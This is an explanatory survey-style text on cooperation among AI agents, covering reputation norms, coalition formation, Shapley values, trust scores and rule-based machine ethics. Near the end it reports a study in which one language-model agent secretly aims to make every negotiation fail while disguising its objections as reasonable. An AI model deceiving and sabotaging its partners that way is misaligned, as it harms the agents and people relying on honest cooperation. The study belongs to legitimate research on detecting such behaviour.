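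The leading eight agree on five of the eight assessments. Four of these concern good recipients, where any donor that helps becomes good and any donor that refuses becomes bad. The fifth is that a good donor stays good when it refuses a bad recipient. The other three assessments also concern bad recipients, and the eight possible combinations of those three produce the eight rules. The leading eight include simple standing and stern judging but not image scoring or shunning, because the latter two penalise a justified refusal.

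"Good" is as narrow a term here as "cooperate". It applies only to giving or withholding help, so B's hidden cargo counts against B only if another moral rule has already given B a bad reputation.

### When a good name is worth its cost

A self-interested agent will give something up to earn a good reputation only if that reputation later brings it enough help. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) derives this condition as groundwork for its tests of gossip among language-model agents. The agents alternate between giving and receiving, and no two meet twice. Each round of delay multiplies a payoff's value by γ, which is at most 1 and can also be read as the chance that there will be another round.

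Suppose that everybody sees every act, that all agents help until somebody refuses, and that nobody helps again after that. A donor that helps now and for ever pays c, receives b a round later, pays c again, and so on. For γ below 1, this is worth

$$-c+\gamma b-\gamma^2c+\gamma^3b-\dots=(\gamma b-c)(1+\gamma^2+\gamma^4+\dots)=\frac{\gamma b-c}{1-\gamma^2}$$

A donor that refuses saves c but neither gives nor gets anything afterwards, which is worth 0. Helping is at least as good when γb ≥ c, or

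$$\gamma\ge\frac{c}{b}$$

With b = 3 and c = 1, the threshold is one third. Helping forever is worth 8.9 at γ = 0.9 and −0.42 at γ = 0.2. The condition is mild, since a game with a one-in-three chance of another round lasts only 1.5 rounds on average.

The punishment in this argument is drastic, because one broken-down truck would end all help for everyone. Zhu and colleagues also consider agents that rely on public gossip and refuse to help only those that a recipient has reported for refusing. They conclude that the same threshold applies, but their proof leaves out one case. When a donor with a clean record meets a recipient with a bad one, it is supposed to refuse, and the recipient's honest report then ruins the donor's record too. At γ = 0.9 and with clean partners afterwards, the donor gets 8.9 in total if it helps the cheat and nothing if it refuses. Donors therefore have no incentive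 to punish cheats, which is also the flaw in image scoring. Simple standing and stern judging fix this because agents can look up the recipient's record and excuse the refusal.

Cooperation also collapses if the agents know which round is the last. A donor in the last round has no further use for a good reputation, so it refuses to help. A donor in the round before foresees that its reputation won't affect the last round, so it refuses too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. A builder can avoid this by ending the interaction at random, so that another round is always possible.

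Even when the interaction has no fixed end, universal refusal remains an equilibrium. If everybody refuses to help regardless of what the reports contain, an agent that helps loses c and gets nothing back. The inequality shows when cooperation can persist once agents expect it of each other, but if everybody starts by refusing, no agent has a reason to start helping.

### How complicated the rule has to be

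In *Social norm complexity and past reputations in the evolution of cooperation*, Santos, Santos and Pacheco (2018) tested whether more detailed rules do better. They added a fourth piece of information, the recipient's previous reputation, which gives 65,536 possible assessment rules and 256 strategies for acting on them. They measured a rule's complexity by counting the terms in the shortest logical formula for when a donor earns a good reputation. Image scoring needs one term ("helped") and simple standing needs two ("helped, or the recipient is bad"). Stern judging needs four ("helped and the recipient is good, or refused and the recipient is bad"), and the most complex rules need 32.

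In simulated populations of 50, with b = 5, c = 1 and error rates of 1%, stern judging led to help in more than 90% of encounters. No more complex rule did better, and only about 0.2% of all rules exceeded 90%. Simple standing did well when players could choose from third-order strategies, but cooperation fell when they could use fourth-order ones.

Santos and colleagues found a pattern in the successful rules. A donor earns a good name by helping a recipient that is good now and was good before, and a good donor loses that name by helping one that is bad now and was bad before. Only four of the leading eight rules fit this pattern. Simple standing does not fit the second half, because it lets agents help persistent cheats without penalty. That leniency can be harmful, since Nowak and Sigmund's cycles began with agents who helped everyone.

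This is encouraging for anyone building such a system, because a rule that fits in one sentence performs as well as any. Santos and colleagues add that, in earlier research on online trading, publishing a seller's detailed history did not produce more cooperation than publishing its latest rating. They caution that their model would need changes before it applied to such platforms. One important assumption of the model is that reputations are public, so when an observer makes a mistake, everybody shares it.

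### Private and mistaken opinions

In Hilbe and colleagues' model, each agent keeps its own list of who is good and who is bad, and may miss or misread an act. Two agents that apply the same rule can then disagree about a third, and the disagreement can spread. Suppose A thinks B is bad, C thinks B is good, and D refuses to help B. Under stern judging, A approves of D and C condemns D, although both saw the same refusal.

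Their main simulations gave 50 agents a choice of three strategies: one of the leading eight, helping everyone, or helping no one. Agents tended to copy whoever earned more. Helping gave the recipient five times what the helper gave up. Each onlooker had a 90% chance of seeing an act, and those who learned of an act misread it 5% of the time. The table lists the three entries on which the rules differ and how often agents used each rule in the long run.

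| Rule | Good agent helps a bad one | Bad agent helps a bad one | Bad agent refuses a bad one | Time in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Good | Good | Bad | 30.0% |
| L2 (consistent standing) | Bad | Good | Bad | 89.1% |
| L3 (simple standing) | Good | Good | Good | 0.5% |
| L4 | Good | Bad | Good | 0.1% |
| L5 | Bad | Good | Good | 0.5% |
| L6 (stern judging) | Bad | Bad | Good | 0.0% |
| L7 (staying) | Good | Bad | Bad | 24.4% |
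| L8 (judging) | Bad | Bad | Bad | 50.0% |

L3 to L6 fail because of their verdicts in the last column, under which a bad agent becomes good by refusing another bad agent. Defectors therefore regain a good reputation whenever they meet each other. In mixed populations, agents using these rules regarded between 31% and 50% of the defectors as good. L8 survives half the time, but only because its users end up judging everyone bad and never help, which makes them equivalent to defectors.

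Stern judging is the best rule when opinions are public, but it cannot distinguish cooperators from defectors when opinions are private. Under this rule, two observers of the same act reach the same verdict only if they agree both about the recipient and about what the donor did, or disagree about both. If a is the share of agents on whom they agree and each misreads 5% of acts, then each round in which they judge everybody afresh multiplies a − ½ by 0.81. Observers who start in full agreement agree on about 56% of agents after ten rounds, and their agreement eventually falls to the 50% expected by chance. Disagreement spreads less under simple standing, because observers who disagree about a recipient still agree that a donor who helped it is good.

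Consistent standing did best, but its average cooperation rate rarely exceeded 65%, because disagreements took a long time to resolve and new errors occurred in the meantime. Consistent standing may also decline when it competes with strategies that differ from it in a single entry. Most of the rules failed the three-way contest, even though it was an easy test that left out such similar strategies.

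Agents in these simulations never discuss one another, and Hilbe and colleagues suggest that rules which fail when opinions are private could still work if agents talked. *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (2024) cites later models of gossip, public institutions, and reputations with finer grades than "good" and "bad". *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* considers agents that sometimes act or judge more kindly than their rule requires. This kindness can stop a feud that began with a misreading, but it also benefits agents that really do cheat.

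*Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* replaces the two labels with a sliding scale. In that model, missing information mainly changes how fast opinions settle, and how quickly a rule recovers from one disagreement depends mainly on how it judges a good agent that helps a bad one. This creates a trade-off for designers. Giving a bad mark for helping a persistent cheat, as Santos and colleagues' pattern requires, keeps out indiscriminate helpers but prolongs misunderstandings. L2, L6 and L8 all give that mark, and in Hilbe and colleagues' analysis L2 could take a long time to recover, while L6 and L8 were the least likely to recover at all.

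The most direct remedy for builders seems to be a shared register, because stern judging works well when everyone sees the same verdicts. But a shared register also gives dishonest agents a single target, and fake ratings already fill the public registries for AI agents.

### Learning to cooperate without being given the rule

Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026), in *The Reciprocity Gradient*, study an agent that must learn from its payoffs how to treat others. In their game, a donor gives any amount from 0 to 1, and the recipient then publishes a number from 0 to 1 about the donor. The other agents follow fixed rules, while the learner has one neural network for choosing gifts and another for choosing reports. Nobody tells it that a high number means "good".

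The difficulty is that a gift costs something at once, while any return comes later and from somebody else. Looking at its payoffs alone, the learner can hardly tell which past gift earned the present one. The method deals with this in four steps:

1. The learner watches the other agents and fits a model of how each one gives and reports.
2. It replays the recorded meetings with these models in place of the real agents.
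3. It calculates how a small change in its own gifts or reports would pass through everybody's reputations and alter its total payoff. This derivative is the "reciprocity gradient".
4. It adjusts both networks in the direction that raises the payoff, then plays against the real agents again.

In the shortest such chain, the learner's gift a changes the recipient's report σ, which changes the learner's reputation s, which changes the gift a′ that a later partner makes. Giving slightly more pays if

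$$b\cdot\frac{\partial a'}{\partial s}\cdot\frac{\partial s}{\partial \sigma}\cdot\frac{\partial \sigma}{\partial a}>c$$

The product of the three slopes has to exceed c/b, much as γ had to. Under stern judging, a larger gift to a recipient with a bad reputation lowers the report, so the last slope is negative and the learner gives less. The learner can therefore learn to refuse cheats without being programmed to. The full calculation also adds up all the longer chains.

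The main test had b = 10, c = 1 and two partners. One never gave anything, and the other gave more when its own reputation and the learner's were high. Over 20 runs, the learner averaged 99% of the full-cooperation payoff, and in every run it learned to vary both its gifts and its reports. Three standard reinforcement-learning methods reached 69% to 80% and treated all partners alike.

The same agents could meet repeatedly in that test, so part of the success may have come from direct reciprocity. The learner's score fell to 79% when each pair met only once per episode in each role, and this figure is more relevant to a market of strangers. The learner still gave according to reputation, but its reports became the same for everyone. Results were also less steady against two partners that used stern judging. Seven of 10 runs found a policy that depended on the recipient's reputation, and the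 other three settled on a constant gift. Lin and colleagues report scores of 93% to 95% against larger groups of such partners, but giving to everybody was close to the best policy there, so those scores are weak evidence that the learner was giving according to reputation.

The learner also joins a population that already has working rules. Lin and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Nicolas Anastassacos and others in which learning agents failed to develop cooperation from scratch unless some agents among them had fixed strategies or they received an extra reward for strategies that do well against copies of themselves. So somebody still has to supply the rule, or at least the first agents that follow it. The learner also follows the rule only for its payoff. In a prisoner's dilemma against two stern-judging partners, it also learned to defect against partners in good standing to collect the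 payoff of 5.

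## Forming coalitions when partners may fail

An agent that joins a coalition shares in its partners' earnings and loses when they fail. Before joining, agents have to work out which groups to form, how each group will divide its earnings, and whether any member would rather leave given that division. These questions depend on each other because even the most profitable group can break up over how to divide its earnings.

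### Values, fair shares and the core

Game theorists start from a characteristic function, v, which gives the total that each possible coalition can earn. Suppose A and B would each earn 2 alone and C would earn 1. A and B would earn 8 together, either would earn 5 with C, and all three would earn 12 together. The function doesn't specify how members divide the total, since they can pay each other. The coalition of all three earns the most. The next best arrangement, with A and B as a pair and C alone, earns 9.

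The Shapley value, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, is one way to divide the 12. It gives each haulier the average amount it adds to the total when the hauliers join one at a time, taken over every possible order. The method averages over orders because what a haulier adds depends on who has already joined.

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 2 | 6 | 4 |
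| A, C, B | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| B, A, C | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| B, C, A | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| C, A, B | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| C, B, A | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Average | 4.67 | 4.67 | 2.67 |

For n agents, the share of agent i is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr)$$

where N is the set of all agents and S runs over every group that i could join. The fraction is the chance that exactly the members of S have arrived before i.

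A fair division of a coalition's payoff can still give some members a reason to leave. The survey *Graph Neural Networks, Deep Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Topic Modeling* (2025) therefore distinguishes the Shapley value, which concerns fairness, from the core, which concerns stability.

A coalition structure and a set of payments are in the core if no group of agents could earn more by itself than its members receive in total. The Shapley shares pass this test because A and B together receive 9.33, which is more than the 8 they could earn as a pair, either of them together with C receives 7.33, more than the 5 available to that pair, and each haulier gets more than it would alone. An equal split of 4 each also passes, but it gives A and B exactly the 8 they could earn as a pair. If C held out for 5, A and B would have 7 left and would do better without C.

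Some games have an empty core. If every pair could earn 9, any division of the 12 would leave some pair with 8 or less, and that pair could gain by leaving. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier (2010), in *Sequentially optimal repeated coalition formation under uncertainty*, add that even checking whether the core is empty is intractable in general.

### The effect of unreliable partners

These values assume that everybody delivers. Based on their records so far, B and C each have an estimated 0.75 chance of delivering. Suppose that A always delivers, that B and C fail independently, and that a joint venture earns nothing if any member fails. The values for working alone stay the same because they already average over good and bad jobs. The coalition of all three is now worth 12 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 6.75.

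| Coalition structure | Total if everybody delivers | Expected total if B and C may fail |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C together | 12 | 6.75 |
| A with B, C alone | 9 | 7 |
| A with C, B alone | 7 | 5.75 |
| B with C, A alone | 7 | 4.81 |
| Everyone alone | 5 | 5 |

The best choice is now for A and B to work as a pair. Adding C would raise their expected earnings by only 0.75, from 6 to 6.75, and C can earn 1 alone. One more on-time delivery would change this by raising C's estimated reliability to 0.80 and the value of the larger coalition to 7.2, which is more than the total of 7 that the pair and C would earn separately.

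The assumption of independence matters more. If B and C use the same bridge and fail only on days when it closes, all three deliver 75% of the time and their coalition is worth 9. A cannot learn this from separate reliability scores for B and C, so it would also need to record which failures happened together.

### Hedonic games

In a hedonic game, each agent ranks the coalitions it could join based only on who is in them, without bargaining over money. The ranking can reflect virtues as well as earnings, so A might prefer working alone to joining any coalition with B because B hides hazardous cargo.

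Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, set out three tests of stability for these games:

- A structure is Nash-stable if no agent would rather move alone to another coalition or stand by itself.
- It is individually stable if no agent can gain by such a move without making a member of the coalition it joins worse off.
- It is core-stable if no group of agents could all gain by leaving together.

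A structure can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose the hauliers rank coalitions by expected earnings and always split the earnings equally. A and B get 3 each as a pair, and each of the three gets 2.25 if they all work together. The coalition of all three is Nash-stable, because A and B would get only 2 alone and C would get 1. But it isn't core-stable, since A and B would both gain by leaving as a pair. If they do, the new structure is core-stable but not Nash-stable, because C would like to join them.

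Nash stability does not depend on whether A and B would accept C, and here they would refuse. It therefore suits systems in which agents can join any group they like. Individual stability is suitable for hauliers who choose their partners.

Some hedonic games have no Nash-stable structure. In an example from Guo and colleagues' appendix, a strong agent earns 0.85 alone and a weak one earns 0.25, but each earns 0.32 if they work together. Whenever the two are apart, the weak agent prefers to join the strong one, which then prefers to leave.

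### Why the search becomes hard

Three agents can form 5 coalition structures, ten can form 115,975, and twenty can form about 52 trillion. Researchers call the task of finding the structure with the highest total value "coalition structure generation". *Faster Optimal Coalition Structure Generation via Offline Coalition Selection and Graph-Based Search* (2024) lists collaboration among trucking companies as one of its applications.

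Dynamic programming avoids checking every structure by solving small groups first. It compares the value of each pair working together with their value working apart, and keeps the higher one. It then compares the value of each group of three with the best results for every way of splitting it in two, and continues with larger groups up to the full set. With the freight case's expected values, the best result for A and B is 6, so splitting off C gives 7, which is more than 6.75.

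Dynamic programming considers every way to split each group of agents in two. In each split, an agent is in one part, in the other, or outside the group, so the work grows roughly as 3ⁿ. Twenty agents require about 3.5 billion steps, far fewer than the 52 trillion possible coalition structures, but the number of steps roughly triples with each added agent. According to *Subspace-Focused Search for Optimal Coalition Structure Generation* (2026), dynamic programming must also run to completion before it gives an answer. Branch-and-bound methods produce usable answers along the way, and heuristics are fast but do not guarantee the best structure. *A Multiagent Path Search Algorithm for Large-Scale Coalition Structure Generation* (Taguelmimt, Aknine and colleagues, 2025) addresses large sets of agents.

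Twenty agents can form more than a million coalitions, and somebody has to estimate the value of each. A search for the highest total estimated value will tend to pick coalitions whose members look more reliable than they are, however fast the search runs.

### Clans of trusted agents

An agent can limit its search for partners to agents it already trusts. Griffiths and Luck (2003), in *Coalition Formation through Motivation and Trust*, proposed "clans", groups of agents that trust each other and have similar aims. Their agents follow a belief-desire-intention design with added motivations, which vary in strength over time and generate goals.

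An agent considers starting a clan if it often fails to find partners, if many of its plans need help, if it lacks information about most other agents, or if its joint projects keep failing. It then invites the agents it trusts most and tells them its most frequent goals, so they can judge whether joining would be useful. Members share information about who can do what. They also acquire a "kinship" motivation, which makes helping another member worthwhile in itself. A member leaves if it stops benefiting or comes to distrust the others.

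In simulations with randomly generated agents, clans with a strong kinship motivation had fewer failed projects and more successful ones than agents without clans. When the kinship motivation was weak, agents in clans completed fewer projects than they would have without clans, because the extra reasoning took time away from acting. They had fewer failures only because they attempted fewer projects. Griffiths and Luck conclude that clans bring benefits "at a significant cost". They kept the population closed, so the simulations did not test whether clans cope with unfamiliar agents that join and leave.

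Coalitions can also serve simply to share information. In 2014, Peleteiro, Burguillo and Chong, in *Exploring Indirect Reciprocity in Complex Networks using Coalitions and Rewiring*, let players of the donation game join groups whose members told each other their image scores. Members did not have to help one another. Players chose between groups by a coalition score:

$$\text{coalition score}=\ln(\text{number of members})\times\text{average image score}$$

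Cooperation improved when players could join such groups and replace their worst-rated contacts. The logarithm gives larger groups higher scores because they have more information to share, but it also lets a large, mediocre group outrank a small, good one. For example, a group of twenty with an average of 1 scores 3.0, which is higher than the 2.7 scored by a group of three with an average of 2.5.

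### Paying partners before the work starts

Blankenburg, Dash and colleagues (2005), in *Trusted Kernel-Based Coalition Formation*, built trust into the values themselves and added a way to make members pay what they owe. Their agents ask each other to carry out tasks, and each game runs as follows:

1. Every agent encrypts its valuations, its costs and its ratings of the others, and sends the result to everybody. The agents release their keys only after all of them have confirmed that they hold every message, so nobody can adapt its report to the others'.
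2. They multiply the value of each task by their trust in the agent that would do it, subtract the costs, and choose the structure with the highest expected total.
3. They divide each coalition's earnings according to the kernel, a rule that balances what any two members could gain by leaving each other.
4. They pay each other.
5. They do the work and update their trust.

In the freight case, A could leave B and work with C. That pair would earn 3.75, and after giving C the 1 it could earn alone, A would keep 2.75. B's best alternative is to earn 2 alone. Because A's alternative is better by 0.75, the kernel gives A 0.75 more than B when dividing the 6 they earn together, so A gets 3.375 and B gets 2.625. Blankenburg and colleagues chose the kernel because, unlike the core, it is never empty.

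Payments pass along a chain. Suppose hauliers A, B and C work together for shares of 4.67, 4.67 and 2.67, but the work will bring them 2, 3 and 7. C sends B 4.33 in locked digital cash, which B can check but not yet spend. B then pays A 2.67 from its own funds. Once A confirms the payment, C releases the key to the cash, leaving B with the extra 1.67 it is due.

This does more to protect the division of the money than to make sure the work gets done. A haulier can take its share and then fail to deliver, and its only penalty is lower trust in later games. That penalty has little effect on an agent that can return under a new name, as Kerr and Cohen's dishonest sellers did.

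The scheme also doesn't make lying unprofitable in every case. Blankenburg and colleagues show only that an agent cannot work out which lie would be profitable, because it doesn't know the others' figures when it reports its own. Hauliers that deal with each other every week could learn roughly what those figures are.

Their test had six agents, coalitions of at most three, and 200 games with changing tasks. The agents settled on the best coalition structure after about 167 games. Each time, they computed the exact best structure for their current estimates, so the delay came from learning how reliable everyone was. Payments settled at about the 200th game and sometimes jumped before then because the kernel is sensitive to small changes in trust. Agent A has a record of only ten jobs with B and two with C.

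### Learning about partners by working with them

Chalkiadakis and Boutilier treat coalition formation as a learning problem. Each agent has a hidden type, such as "good electrician", and its partners update their beliefs about that type after every project.

In their example, a skilled carpenter believes that one electrician is good with probability 0.5, medium with probability 0.3 and bad with probability 0.2. An ambitious house earns 1,000 if it succeeds, which happens with probability 0.8, 0.4 or 0.1 for a good, medium or bad electrician, so it is worth 540 on average. A moderate house earns 500 if it succeeds, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, so it is worth 415 on average. The carpenter should therefore propose the ambitious house.

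If that house fails, the carpenter uses Bayes' rule to lower the estimated chance that the electrician is good from 0.5 to 0.22. Another ambitious house with the same electrician is then worth 370, and a moderate one 391. An ambitious house with a second electrician, whom the carpenter had rated lower at the start, is now worth 430. A single failure can therefore change both the best partner and the best project for a given partner.

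An agent that always picks the partner that looks best may never learn that another is better. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier's most successful method adds a bonus to each option for what the agent might learn from it. The bonus is the value of perfect information, which is the average amount the agent would gain if it learned its partners' true types and could change its choice.

The freight case shows how this works, if C's true rate p takes the place of a type and the total takes the place of A's own share. After two on-time jobs out of two, A's beliefs about p follow the curve 3p². If A treats B's rate as exactly 0.75, the coalition of all three is worth 9p, which beats the alternative of 7 when p is above 7/9. The bonus is

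$$\int_{7/9}^{1}(9p-7)\,3p^2\,dp\approx0.57$$

This raises the coalition's score from 6.75 to 7.32, so A should bring C in. The bonus is too high, because one job would not reveal p exactly. A single trial reduces expected earnings by 0.25 and raises them by an average of 0.15 in each later round, so it is worthwhile only if the hauliers expect at least two more rounds.

The main tests used agents that formed companies to bid for software projects over 500 rounds. Some began with no idea of their partners' quality, and others began with mistaken beliefs. The table covers the tests in which agents negotiated at length before each project. It shows their average earnings in the last 50 rounds as a percentage of what fully informed agents earned.

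| How agents chose | 5 agents, no prior idea | 5 agents, mistaken beliefs | 10 agents, no prior idea | 10 agents, mistaken beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the information bonus | 50% | 46% | 77% | 74% |
| Assuming each partner's likeliest type | 92% | 41% | 70% | 55% |
| Looking only at the next payoff | 28% | 35% | 62% | 58% |

The information bonus was the best of these methods in three of the four settings, and it performed only slightly worse when agents started with mistaken beliefs. Assuming the most likely type worked very well with five agents and no prior information, but much worse when the initial beliefs were wrong.

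High earnings did not require stable coalitions. In 60 runs with five agents, those using the bonus never settled into a stable arrangement, yet they earned the most when beliefs were mistaken. They remained unsure about many of the other agents because they only needed to learn what affected their choices. A builder who wants steady partnerships, for example to keep costs predictable, would have to make stability a separate goal.

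### When better work earns too little

Trusted partners help each other do better work, but they gain from better work only if the market rewards it. In *Expertise and Trust-based formation of effective coalitions*, Sen, Goswami and Airiau (2006) analysed ART, the shared testbed for trust models, in which agents appraise paintings for clients. They assumed that each agent was an expert on paintings from one of six periods and that coalition members always helped each other honestly.

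When two of ten agents formed a coalition, their average error was 20% lower than that of an agent working alone. Under ART's rule for distributing clients, this earned them only 2.3% more clients each, and the advantage shrank as the population grew. Sen and colleagues proposed distributing clients in inverse proportion to error, which would give the pair 25% more clients. These figures exclude the cost of finding partners and the risk of dishonest ones, so the 2.3% advantage could easily disappear in practice.

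### Do language models form stable coalitions?

Guo and colleagues tested coalition formation with six language-model agents, two each based on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B. In each of 2,400 episodes, the agents formed groups to answer a question. One agent could move between groups per round, until no agent chose to move or 30 rounds had passed.

A structured prompt asked each agent to list the members' skills, look for gaps and overlaps, estimate how well each group would do, consider the coordination overhead, and state a preference. With this prompt, 73.2% of episodes ended in a Nash-stable structure, compared with 41.8% under a plain prompt and 58.4% when the agents reasoned step by step without the structure. The accuracy of the groups' answers also rose from 0.72 to 0.81. Stability fell from 82.3% with four agents to 57.2% with ten.

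The paper's own payoffs do not support the claim of stability. They come from the formula

$$v(S)=\text{average over skills of the best member's score}-0.15\,|S|^{1.3}$$

which the members of S share equally. In the paper's worked example, agent 1 gets 0.10 in a pair and 0.02 in a group of three, which Guo and colleagues present as a trade-off between skills and coordination costs. They do not mention that agent 1 would get 0.31 alone.

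The same is true of the six agents in the experiment. Each would get between 0.51 and 0.57 alone, at most 0.19 in any pair, and less than 0.05 in any group of three. Even two agents with perfect scores in every skill would get only 0.32 each as a pair. The only Nash-stable structure under the formula is every agent working alone.

The agents rarely chose to all stay alone. An appendix reports that episodes with six agents ended with 2.8 coalitions on average. At most 36% of those episodes can have ended with every agent alone, and only if all the others ended with all six in one group. That is about half the reported rate of stability.

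The explanation is that Guo and colleagues checked for stability by asking each agent three times whether it would prefer each of the other groups and taking the majority answer, rather than by comparing payoffs. The prompt in the appendix gives the agents the skill scores but not the cost formula, so they had to guess the cost of coordination.

"Stable" therefore means that no agent said it wanted to move. That is useful to a builder who wants agents to stop regrouping and start working, but it isn't evidence that the agents were in the groups that gave them the highest payoffs. Guo and colleagues also find that stability closely tracks how consistently agents answer the same question. Their test is partly responsible for this result, because an agent that keeps changing its answer is likely to ask to move eventually.

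Another reason for caution is that *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives the same two figures, 73.2% and 58.4%, for tests with 4, 8 and 16 agents instead of six. Two separate experiments are unlikely to match to a tenth of a percentage point. The models also date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

### Dividing the gains between language models

In *Shapley-Coop*, Hua, Chen and colleagues (2025) take the group as given and ask how language-model agents should share its earnings. In their simplest test, the Escape Room, one agent must pull a lever at a cost of 1 so that the other can leave through a door and collect 10. Neither agent has a reason to pull the lever without being paid. They gain 9 together and nothing alone, so the Shapley value gives each 4.5, and the agent that leaves should pay the other 5.5.

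Before acting, each agent considers whether its plan would help or harm the others, and asks for or offers payment accordingly. After the task, it estimates its contribution from the record and negotiates a final payment. Agents make offers in a fixed format, with reasons, and the others accept, reject or counter them. Hua and colleagues report that ordinary negotiation failed to settle the division in the Escape Room, while their method led to cooperation. They also report better cooperation in a battle game and a simulated software company.

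The printed formula for the final step mistakenly replaces an agent's contribution to each possible group with its contribution to the full group. The weights add up to 1, so the result is the amount the full group would lose without that agent. In the Escape Room, each agent could then claim the whole 9. In the freight case, A and B could each claim 7 and C could claim 4, which adds up to 18 when there is only 12 to share. The agents would have to bargain these claims down, and an agent that has already collected the money has little reason to hand it over unless it is bound by a contract or has a reputation to protect.

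Calculating each agent's contribution properly requires knowing how smaller groups would have performed. *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026) defines the value of each subset of a team of language models as how well that subset performs alone. One small model rarely won the right to do coding tasks but still had a fairly high Shapley value, because it helped judge the others' plans and added to the shared memory. Payment per completed task would not have reflected this contribution. But the number of subsets doubles with every extra agent, so the method suits small teams.

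*Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (2026) combines team selection with Shapley shares and a price for communication. Its results come from a simulation with artificial agents, and testing with real language models remains future work.

### Using trust inside a group

After a group forms, its members still have to decide how closely to check each other's work. In the survival game of *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026), checking a teammate's work costs a coin, while relying on a wrong answer can be fatal. Four of the more capable models learned to check reliable partners 60% to 85% less than partners with no history. Smaller models, particularly Gemini 2.5 Flash, reduced their checking little or not at all.

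After a teammate made a mistake, GPT-5.1 and Gemini Pro mostly increased their checks on that teammate, while Claude Opus and Sonnet rechecked the whole team, including members who had never made one. In every scenario with unreliable teammates, the model that formed trust fastest finished with the most coins, and the model that never formed trust finished with the fewest. Almost all of the deaths of the model that never formed trust came from a penalty for indecision, so the result depends partly on how severe that penalty is.

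An agent may recognise an unreliable partner and still not act on that knowledge. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) had five language-model agents negotiate a series of projects. Each deal covered five issues and needed four of the five votes. One agent's secret goal was for every negotiation to fail, but it had to make its objections sound reasonable.

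After each game, the agents rated one another. Some reported good and bad acts, which a program converted into trust scores with the beta formula. Others either scored their partners on five measures, such as how often a partner cast the deciding vote against a deal, or chose their own criteria. These ratings were the only information that carried over to the next game.

The agents identified the saboteur within a few games, and the beta formula did so reliably in every condition. But agents that merely received the trust scores did not reach significantly more agreements than agents without them. When the prompt also explained how to use the scores, the agreement rate rose by up to 23 percentage points.

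Reaching more agreements does not always benefit the agents that sign them. In baseline runs without trust scores, GPT-5.4-Mini with reasoning turned off reached a deal 99.5% of the time, but in about two-thirds of the games the deal left at least one party worse off than no deal would have.

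## Programming an agent to reason morally

Trust scores help agent A predict whether agent B will deliver, but A also has to decide whether a job is morally acceptable. One approach is to write ethics as rules and principles that a program applies to the facts. People can then read the rules, change them and trace a decision back to them.

A moral rule is a statement that an act is moral or immoral in given circumstances. An ethical principle is a procedure for deciding which act is right, given what is possible, desired and moral. The decision can go against a moral rule. For example, some philosophers accept that a starving orphan may take an apple from a supermarket, even if stealing is immoral.

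### From facts to a verdict

Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2016), in *Ethical Judgment of Agents’ Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems*, keep rules and principles separate in what they call the ethical judgment process. Their agent has beliefs and desires, and works through four stages:

1. It turns what it observes into beliefs and updates its desires.
2. It finds the acts that are possible, given their preconditions, and the acts that it desires, either for themselves or for their consequences.
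3. It finds the acts that are moral. It looks up which values each act supports in the situation, then applies its moral rules, which can refer to acts or to values.
4. It tests the acts against its ethical principles, each of which returns yes or no, and chooses according to an order of preference among the principles.

Separating values from rules reduces the number of rules a designer has to write. If giving to a poor agent supports generosity, a single rule that generosity is good covers every such gift. Similarly, if A treats declaring a hazardous load and admitting a delay as ways of supporting honesty, one rule covers both. A designer who prefers a code of duties can write rules about particular acts instead.

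In *Ethics and autonomous agents*, Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues (2018) give the example of Robin Hood, who can either give money to a poor peasant or court Marian, and desires both. One of his moral rules makes it moral to give to the poor, and none covers courting. His only ethical principle accepts an act if it is possible, desired and moral.

| | Possible | Desired | Moral | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
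| Give to the peasant | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Court Marian | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Give, once he has no desire to | Yes | No | Yes | No |

If Robin Hood has both desires, he gives. If he lacks the desire to give, neither act passes and he cannot use the principle to decide what to do, which Boissier and colleagues call a dilemma. He faces another if he fails to notice that the peasant is poor, because giving is then neither desired nor moral. They add that courting Marian would become right if giving were impossible, but that doesn't follow from the principle as they state it, since no rule makes courting moral in either case. Robin Hood would need a second, more lenient principle for when no act passes the first.

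Cointe and colleagues' Robin Hood program has six principles in order of preference. Its Robin Hood wants to court Marian and steal from the rich, and has no desire to give. The program goes down the list and uses the first principle that at least one act satisfies. The top principle requires an act to be possible, desired and moral, and no act is all three. The second puts moral acts first, and only giving to poor Paul satisfies it, so Robin Hood gives to Paul. If the second and third principles were swapped, the program would return a tie between courting Marian, robbing Prince John and robbing Peter.

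The order of the principles determines what Robin Hood does, and nothing in the framework favours one order over another, so somebody has to choose it. Cointe and colleagues respond that splitting ethics into separate parts lets people who aren't AI specialists set them. That helps with openness, but it doesn't help two owners who want different orders.

A deeper objection is that a program that looks up entries in a list is not reasoning morally at all. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) describe two relevant accounts of moral agency in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*. Himma holds that a moral agent must be able to choose freely, deliberate about what it ought to do, and understand moral rules as well as apply them, which Himma thinks requires consciousness. Moor allows for a lesser kind, the "explicit ethical agent", which uses ethical knowledge in its decisions. Robin Hood's program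 is of this lesser kind, which is enough for A because A needs to turn down hidden hazardous cargo for a reason its owner can check. The people who wrote a bad rule therefore remain to blame for it.

The process is also limited in practice because its verdicts have no degrees and it judges single acts rather than long plans. Cointe and colleagues did not test the first stage in the Robin Hood program, because they supplied the beliefs directly. Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier have built the process into agents that trade financial assets according to their stakeholders' values. An agent can also use it to judge what others do.

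### One dilemma under three principles

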